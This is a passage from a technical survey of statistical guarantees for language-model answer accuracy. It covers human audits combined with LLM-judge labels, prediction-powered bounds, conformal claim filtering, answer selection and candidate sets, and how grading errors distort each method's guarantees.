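The second holds for any sample size. It pairs each human-checked answer with a block of judged answers (12 in the example). For each pair, it adds the block's measured risk to the judge's error on the checked answer, then applies a general bound for averages to these sums.

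The third uses exact binomial bounds. The difference between the human and the judge label can be −1, 0 or 1, and the binomial distribution allows only two values. Einbinder and colleagues therefore replace −1 with 0, which drops the credit for false fails:

true risk ≤ measured risk + joint share of false passes

They bound the two terms separately and give most of δ to the second, which depends on the small human sample. This form suits a grader that almost never marks a correct answer wrong. With Judge A, the measured risk of 4.5% already has an upper bound of 5.3%, so the test fails even before counting any false passes.

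### How the bounds performed in tests

Einbinder and colleagues tested all three forms on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The system gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the set had to contain the right label at least 85% of the time, with a δ of 10%. An image classifier that was right about 81% of the time supplied the machine labels.

With 130 human labels, the normal approximation missed the target in 18 of 100 random splits, nearly twice the intended 10%. The exact binomial form did best among the valid methods when labels were few, but the general form did better than it as the number of labels grew. Treating the machine labels as correct produced sets that contained the right label too rarely.

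The second experiment used film reviews. A language model stopped reading a review early once it was confident whether the review was favourable, and the procedure limited the accuracy lost by stopping. With 300 human labels, the exact form stopped earlier than using human labels alone did at most points, while the general form did not stop early at all. With 4,000 labels, the general form did better than using human labels alone, and the exact form no longer had an advantage.

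The ImageNet result overstates how well the exact form would work for question answering. The machine labels in that experiment were constructed so that they could miss errors but never mark a correct prediction as wrong, so dropping the credit for false fails had no effect. Judge models do fail correct answers, often more than they pass wrong ones.

### Which procedure suits which budget

The procedures can be compared on the 400 audited and 5,000 judged answers. Suppose the judge marks the same share of the 5,000 wrong as it did in the audit, so that every procedure estimates a true risk of 2.5%. They then give these upper bounds, at 95% confidence:

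| Procedure | Judge A | Judge B | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.2% | 4.2% | exact |
| Adjusted limit, *Noisy but Valid* | 4.7% | 3.5% | approximate |
| Prediction-powered, normal approximation | 4.0% | 3.3% | approximate |
| Separate bounds, Lee and colleagues | 6.1% | 4.8% | exact |
| Prediction-powered, exact binomial | 6.9% | 4.6% | exact |

(The row for Lee and colleagues gives half of δ to the measured risk and a quarter to each kind of grading error. It leaves out their search for the best cut-off and the averaging with human labels. The last row gives a tenth of δ to the measured risk.)

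Judge A's 4.0% is no improvement on the 3.8% that the same normal approximation gives with human labels alone. Judge B helps under both approximate procedures. *Noisy but Valid* also found that prediction-powered tests usually had more power than its own test. It defends the adjusted limit on the grounds that the operator can use the separate error rates to see what is wrong with a judge, and so choose or improve one.

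Even with Judge B, neither exact procedure that uses the judge beats human labels alone, because each has to bound several quantities at once and the margins add up. With ten times as many human and judged answers, human labels alone would still be ahead at 2.9%, compared with 3.1% for the separate bounds and 3.4% for the exact prediction-powered bound, both with Judge B. The normal approximation would give 2.8%, and would be more trustworthy with 100 wrong answers in the audit than with ten.

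For a 5% limit and a δ of 5%, the choice therefore depends mainly on how many accepted answers people can check:

- With fewer than 59, human labels can't certify the limit, and a judge can't make up for them. An audit that small will probably contain only one or two wrong answers, too few to measure the false pass rate.
- With 59 to several hundred, human labels alone are the best choice. The judge can help choose the score and the threshold beforehand.
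- With a few thousand, the general form of the prediction-powered bound becomes worth trying, provided that the judge disagrees with people less often than the system errs. Otherwise, human labels alone remain better.

With a looser limit, such as 25%, wrong answers are plentiful and a judge becomes useful with fewer labels. The approximate procedures are also reasonable with a few hundred labels if the operator wants a good estimate of the risk and doesn't need a strict guarantee.

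*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for planning how many human labels a study needs when judge ratings supplement them. It says replacing people with a judge may be acceptable when the stakes are low and the quantity being measured is well defined, but it keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

An operator may want to label answers in small batches and stop as soon as the system passes. The binomial test isn't valid when used this way, because each look at the results gives the system another chance to pass by luck. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) provides intervals that stay valid however often the operator looks. A random draw decides which answers people audit, and the intervals are valid because of this draw, so judge errors affect only the number of labels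 needed. In simulations with 500 to 1,500 human labels, the method stayed valid even when the correlation between the judges' errors rose from 0.16 to 0.82. It also needed fewer labels than the alternatives, and the relative reduction was largest when the fewest labels were available.

### Repeating the audit after a change

If the operator changes only the judge, the human labels remain valid. As Fiedler notes, the new judge can grade the same 400 answers, and the operator can recalculate its error rates without paying for new labels. The new judge must also regrade the 5,000 answers. Trying several judges and keeping the one that looks best on the 400 labeled answers is risky, because part of its advantage is luck. *Noisy but Valid* recommends choosing the judge on separate data or dividing δ by the number of judges tried.

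The adjusted limit uses only the judge's error rates, but those rates can change with the answering model, so a new model needs a new audit. In Fiedler's biology example, the same judge's two error rates added up to about 62% for one model and 91% for the other. Fiedler also shows that prediction-powered inference has the same problem. If it uses another model's audit, the only weight that removes the bias is λ = 1/J, where J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. With that weight, the method becomes the Rogan–Gladen correction, which tends to magnify errors when J is small.

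Other changes need new labels for only some answers. A stricter threshold accepts a subset of the same answers, so the operator can reuse the labels in that subset, though there may be too few for the test. A looser threshold needs labels for a random sample of the newly accepted answers, either drawn at the same rate as before or weighted to correct for a different rate. If the definition of correctness changes, people must reconsider every label the change could affect.

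When users start asking different questions, both the true risk and the judge's error rates can change. The operator can detect this by having people check a small random sample of accepted answers every week. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines such a sample with machine labels to compute a running lower bound on the risk. Its method raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the original risk by more than a set tolerance. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks.

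An alarm is strong evidence that the risk has risen. With few human labels, however, the lower bound stays low even if the true risk has doubled, so the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that the risk has not risen. An operator who has promised users a 5% limit should therefore repeat the full test at fixed intervals, and after any known change in the questions, without waiting for an alarm.

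## Answers of several sentences and answers given as sets

A single label of correct or wrong suits a name or a date better than a paragraph, because under a strict definition one false statement among five makes the whole paragraph wrong. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, asked GPT-4 for short biographies and found an unsupported claim in roughly three quarters of them. Even with a perfect confidence score, a system that can only accept or withhold whole answers would have to withhold at least 69% of these biographies to reach a 20% risk.

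An alternative is to use a graded loss, as Kotte does for extracting names from a text. The loss is 1 − F1, so an answer that gets most of the names right has a small loss. The exact binomial bound applies only to yes-or-no labels, so Kotte uses bounds for averages instead. But an average loss of 10% is ambiguous, since it could mean that every answer is slightly wrong or that one in ten is entirely wrong.

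Other designs keep yes-or-no labels and change what the system returns. It can delete doubtful claims, choose among several whole answers, or show the user a set of candidates.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto call their method conformal factuality. The system that Atabuzzaman and colleagues built for image descriptions follows the same plan:

1. A language model writes an answer.
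2. A second prompt splits the answer into separate claims.
3. A scoring rule gives each claim a confidence score. The best rule in Mohri and Hashimoto's tests has the model write five more answers and checks how many of them support the claim.
4. The system deletes every claim that does not score above a threshold.
5. A language model turns the remaining claims back into prose, or replies that it doesn't know if none remain.

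To set the threshold, someone labels every claim in a set of calibration answers. Suppose one of them is this fictitious answer about Mary Shelley:

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She was an English novelist | 0.98 | true |
| She wrote *Frankenstein* | 0.95 | true |
| She was born in London in 1797 | 0.84 | true |
| She married Percy Shelley in 1814 | 0.70 | false |
| She died in London in 1851 | 0.62 | true |

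The couple eloped in 1814 but married in 1816. A threshold of 0.70 is just enough to remove the false claim, and it also removes the true claim about her death. The procedure finds this lowest safe threshold for each of the n calibration answers, sorts the values from low to high, and uses the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose that nine calibration answers have the values 0, 0, 0.31, 0.48, 0.55, 0.70, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.96, with zero for answers that contain no false claim. With α at 20%, the position is 8 and the threshold is 0.88. A new answer with the same five scores would shrink to "Mary Shelley was an English novelist who wrote *Frankenstein*." With α at 40%, the threshold would be 0.70 and the answer would keep her birth as well.

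The guarantee is

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

for new questions from the same source as the calibration questions. It holds on average over calibration sets and has no failure probability δ. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers at a time. With that few, the true share of answers containing a false claim exceeds a 20% limit for about 42% of calibration sets. The guarantee also assumes that the model in the last step neither adds nor drops a claim, so Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of claims beside the text.

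They tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets and labelled GPT-4's claims themselves, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. On biographies, filtering deleted about half of the claims and raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to 80%. On Natural Questions, it deleted a quarter of the claims and raised the share by about 15 percentage points. On competition mathematics, it produced a similar rise by deleting only a tenth of the claims.

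The claims that remain after filtering can be vague. The filtered biography of the Venezuelan athlete Roxana Díaz contains only the facts that she has represented her country in international competitions and taken part in the World Championships. For another athlete, Luis Guillermo Rivera, no claim survived, and the system recommended using a search engine.

### Empty answers count as successes

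Like the guarantee for image descriptions, this one counts an empty answer as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how much this matters for a system that searches for documents before it answers. With N for the event that at least one claim remains, and S for the event that every remaining claim has support,

P(S) = 1 − P(N) + P(N) × P(S given N)

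At a 95% target on Natural Questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave a non-empty answer to 17.2% of the questions, and 89.1% of those answers were fully supported. The formula gives 0.828 + 0.172 × 0.891, or 98.1%. The system therefore beat its target overall, but 11% of its non-empty answers contained an unsupported claim.

The results were better on TriviaQA, where 51% of answers were non-empty and 96% of those had full support. Each test half had only 30 questions, so the 89.1% is based on about five answers at a time. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows the same pattern, reporting full support for only 78% and 72% of non-empty answers in two cases.

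An operator can avoid the problem by treating each non-empty filtered answer as one accepted answer and counting it as wrong if any remaining claim is false. Applying the exact binomial test to thresholds in a fixed order then limits the risk among the answers users receive.

### Choosing among whole answers

Deleting claims is especially harmful when later claims depend on earlier ones. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary unit i and got one of them wrong. The filter removed the wrong step along with the final result, leaving the user with a sum that still had one term to work out.

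*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses among a model's answers without editing them. The model writes 20 answers to each question. A second model scores each claim in an answer, assuming the claims before it are true, and the answer's score is the product of its claim scores. The system discards answers that score below a threshold τ and picks one of the rest at random.

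"I don't know" is always an option, with a fixed weight of 10%. The 20 answers split the other 90% equally, so each has a weight of 4.5%. If five answers pass the threshold, their combined weight is 22.5%, and the system abstains with a probability of 10/32.5, or 31%. It always abstains if none pass, and abstains 10% of the time if all 20 pass.

For each calibration question i, the labels give the probability Hᵢ(τ) that the chosen reply contains a false claim. As with a threshold on single answers, making τ stricter can raise this probability. The procedure therefore replaces Hᵢ(τ) with H̄ᵢ(τ), its highest value at τ or any stricter threshold. It then picks the lowest τ for which

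(H̄₁(τ) + … + H̄ₙ(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

As with claim filtering, the limit holds on average over calibration sets, and abstentions count as successes.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared the two methods using Llama-3.3-70B. On 500 mathematics problems, claim filtering left most solutions incomplete once the target for fully correct replies reached about 60%. The new method lost fewer complete solutions, and the solutions it did give were more often complete as the target rose. On 682 biographies, its answers were more complete and helpful than filtered ones at strict targets. But when the average included abstentions, a judge model gave claim filtering higher scores, evidently because it rated a heavily cut answer above a refusal. When the new method did answer, its biographies were also slightly more likely to contain false claims.

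In these comparisons, GPT-5.4 both labelled the claims and rated the usefulness of the replies, and no human checked the labels or ratings. Calibration also requires labels for 12,640 answers, 20 versions of each of 632 biographies. Few operators could pay people to label that many, so the method depends on a judge model more than claim filtering does.

### How label errors add up

An answer with many claims gives the grader many chances to make a mistake. If each label has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the share of answers with at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.97^c for c claims:

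| Claims in the answer | Answers with a wrong label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 46% |

To keep the share of ten-claim answers with a wrong label at 3%, the error rate per label would have to be 0.3%. In the check by Atabuzzaman and colleagues, a person disagreed with GPT-5.4 on 14% of claims. If 14% of labels were wrong and the errors were independent, 78% of ten-claim answers would have at least one wrong label.

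As with single answers, random errors mostly make the procedure too cautious. If all ten claims in an answer are true, the grader wrongly fails at least one of them 26% of the time. If one of the ten is false, the answer appears fully true only if the grader passes that claim and the other nine, which happens 2.3% of the time (0.03 × 0.97⁹).

Strict targets make this worse. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, as in Rehman and Yeh's experiment, the formula selects the highest of the 30 safe thresholds. If each answer has five claims, a 3% error rate produces four or five wrong labels among the 150 claims. One false fail on a claim that scores 0.99 raises the threshold to 0.99 for every future question.

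A lenient grader is more dangerous. Suppose it passes 30% of false claims and all true ones. If its errors are independent, it passes every claim in an answer with three false claims only 2.7% of the time, but it does so 30% of the time when the answer has one false claim. Filtering removes most false claims, so an answer that is still wrong after filtering will often contain just one, with a high score. The grader is also most likely to pass false claims of this kind. The danger is greater in Rehman and Yeh's experiment because the same model family wrote the answers, split them into claims and checked the claims.

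A grader's errors within an answer are rarely independent. A grader that confuses the subject of a biography with someone of the same name may mislabel most of the claims. In the extreme case, where the labels in each answer are either all right or all wrong, only 3% of answers would have wrong labels, regardless of their length.

Mohri and Hashimoto also tested a looser goal, such as requiring at least 70% of the remaining claims in a biography to be true. A single wrong label then matters less, but the filter kept only slightly more claims, and the user can't tell which of the remaining claims are false.

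### What claim labels miss

An answer can be misleading even if every claim in it is true. Suppose a parent asks what to give a child who has flu and a fever, and the model writes three true claims: aspirin lowers fever, pharmacies sell it without a prescription, and it can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness, in children with flu. If the third claim has a low score, the filter deletes it. The remaining answer still satisfies the guarantee, but following it could seriously harm the child.

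One of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples has a milder form of this fault. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and wrote that it needed more information to know which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. Its claims may all be true, but the user no longer learns that the question was ambiguous.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, propose measuring omissions by checking whether the text left after filtering contains enough correct information to work out the answer. Applied only to answers that had enough information before filtering, this measures the loss caused by the filter. They found that strict targets often left little useful text, and that the guarantee did not hold when the questions changed or the source material included distractions. Their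 measure would detect a missing answer, but it would detect the missing warning about aspirin only if the operator's definition of a sufficient answer included that warning.

There is also no agreed method for splitting text into claims, as Mohri and Hashimoto note. "She was born in London in 1797" can be one claim or two. If it is treated as one and the year is wrong, deleting the claim also removes the correct birthplace. Finer splitting avoids this loss but gives the grader more claims to label and so more chances to make a mistake.

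How an answer is split into claims also changes its scores. If one of the five claims about Mary Shelley is false, 20% of the claims are false. If the claims about her birth and death each become two, the same text has one false claim among seven, or 14%. In Emmenegger and colleagues' method, five claims that each score 0.95 give a product of 0.77, and ten give 0.60, so finer splitting makes an answer less likely to pass a given threshold. An operator therefore has to split answers during use exactly as during calibration, and should compare claim percentages only between systems that split text the same way.

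### Returning a set of candidates

Instead of shortening an answer, a system can return several. The guarantee then takes the form stated in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026):

P(at least one answer in the set is correct) ≥ 1 − α

For a multiple-choice question, a set can always be made to contain the right answer by including every option. For a free-text question, the candidates come from sampling the model repeatedly, and all of them may be wrong. Some earlier methods assumed that this never happens or discarded the calibration questions where it did, so their guarantees do not cover questions that the model can't answer.

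A set can miss for two reasons:

P(miss) = P(no correct candidate) + P(some correct candidate) × P(the filter removes them all)

*SAFER* limits each part separately:

1. For each calibration question, draw answers up to a fixed maximum number.
2. For every smaller number s, count the questions with no correct answer among the first s. Compute the Clopper–Pearson bound on that share.
3. Use the smallest s whose bound is at most α. If even the maximum fails, return no sets at this risk level.
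4. Take the calibration questions that have a correct answer among their s candidates. Set an uncertainty threshold that removes all the correct answers for at most a share β of them, after a small margin.

Step 3 needs no correction for trying many values of s. Adding a sample never removes a correct candidate, so the true miss rate and its bound cannot rise as s grows, a property that confidence thresholds lack.

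The combined limit is α + β − αβ, which is 14.5% when α is 5% and β is 10%. On TriviaQA, the sets from Llama-3.1-8B missed on 13.2% of test questions on average. With β at 10%, the filter reduced the average set from 7.9 answers to 5.5.

*SAFER* claims that the combined limit holds with 95% probability over calibration sets, but its proof does not show this because step 4 controls the removal of correct answers only on average. The test miss rates had a spread of 1.6 points around 13.2%. If the spread is a standard deviation, about a fifth of the splits exceeded 14.5%, though chance variation in the test questions explains part of this.

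### MiRD and questions the model can't answer

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, fix the number of samples in advance and estimate how often they contain no correct answer. If this happens for a share r of N calibration questions, the estimate is

(N × r + 1) / (N + 1)

This value is at least the true rate on average over calibration sets. It is lower than a Clopper–Pearson bound because it carries no guarantee for any particular calibration set.

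MiRD sets the filter using every calibration question, including those without a correct candidate. An answer's uncertainty score is 1 minus the share of samples that agree with it, so a reference answer that no sample matches gets the maximum score, 1. The threshold is again the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, and the filter keeps candidates whose scores are at or below it.

The proof assumes that these reference scores behave like the scores of correct candidates on new questions that have at least one correct candidate. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't follow from drawing all the questions from the same source. They also argue, more simply, that including the failed questions can only raise the threshold, so MiRD keeps every answer that a method leaving them out would keep.

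That is a drawback at strict targets. If 18% of calibration questions have no correct candidate and α is 10%, the threshold is 1 and the filter removes nothing. If α is well above 18%, questions without a correct candidate can be counted as ordinary misses, and the standard conformal argument already limits the total miss rate to α. MiRD's limit, α + (1 − α) × P(no correct candidate), is then looser than necessary, and the extra assumption isn't needed.

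Hu and colleagues tested eight models on three datasets, and the average miss rates stayed below the limits. This result is almost guaranteed for the first stage, because they split the same questions at random 500 times. The average failure rate is therefore the same in both halves, and the limit is one half's rate plus a small correction. With Llama-3.1-8B and five samples, the average miss rate was 17.79% and the limit was 17.82%.

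Their results are more informative about the grader. The same model's samples on TriviaQA contained no correct answer this often:

| Rule for a correct answer | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Similarity above 0.6 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Similarity above 0.7 | 13.5% | 7.6% |
| Entailment | 17.8% | 10.7% |

An operator who limits this failure to 5% would need at most five samples under the most lenient rule. Under the two strictest rules, even 20 samples would be too few, and *SAFER* would return no sets if its maximum were 20.

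### What the user receives

The four designs give users different things and count different events as failures:

| Design | The user receives | A failure is | As a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | a whole answer or an abstention | a wrong answer | accepted answers |
| Claim filtering | a shortened answer, possibly empty | any false claim left | all questions |
| Choice among whole answers | a whole answer or an abstention | any false claim | all questions |
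| Candidate set | several answers | no correct answer in the set | all questions |

Claim filtering suits biographies and summaries, where each sentence is useful on its own, while choosing among whole answers suits reasoning, where a missing step ruins the result. A candidate set helps a user who can check the candidates, such as a librarian with the sources at hand, or a program that can test each one. It is a poor substitute for an answer if the user can't check them. If the correct answer is Tom Felton, a set of five actors that includes him counts as a success, even though the other four names are wrong and the guarantee doesn't identify the right one.

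Grading errors also affect the two designs in opposite ways. A paragraph succeeds only if every claim passes, so false fails accumulate and make the system too cautious. A set needs only one passing candidate, which means that false passes make the system too permissive as candidates are added. Suppose that all the candidates are wrong and the grader passes each with an independent probability of 10%. It will pass at least one of five candidates 41% of the time, and at least one of 20 candidates 88% of the time. The real increase is smaller because repeated samples often contain the same wrong answer, but some of the apparent benefit of drawing more samples may still come from false passes.

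*SAFER* also ran its tests with word overlap, entailment and a small judge model as graders. On TriviaQA and CoQA, the tests of the full procedure with these graders set α to 50%, so the combined limits were 52.5% or higher and easy to meet. For example, with word overlap and β at 5%, Llama-3.1-8B missed on only 14.9% of TriviaQA questions. These tests provide little evidence about strict limits, and none compares the labels with human judgement.

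An audit should target the errors that matter most for each design. For sets, people should check the questions that the grader counted as successes, and they can stop at the first correct candidate in each set. For claim filtering, they should check high-scoring claims, because a false pass can make the threshold too loose and a false fail can make it so strict that many other questions are left with empty answers.
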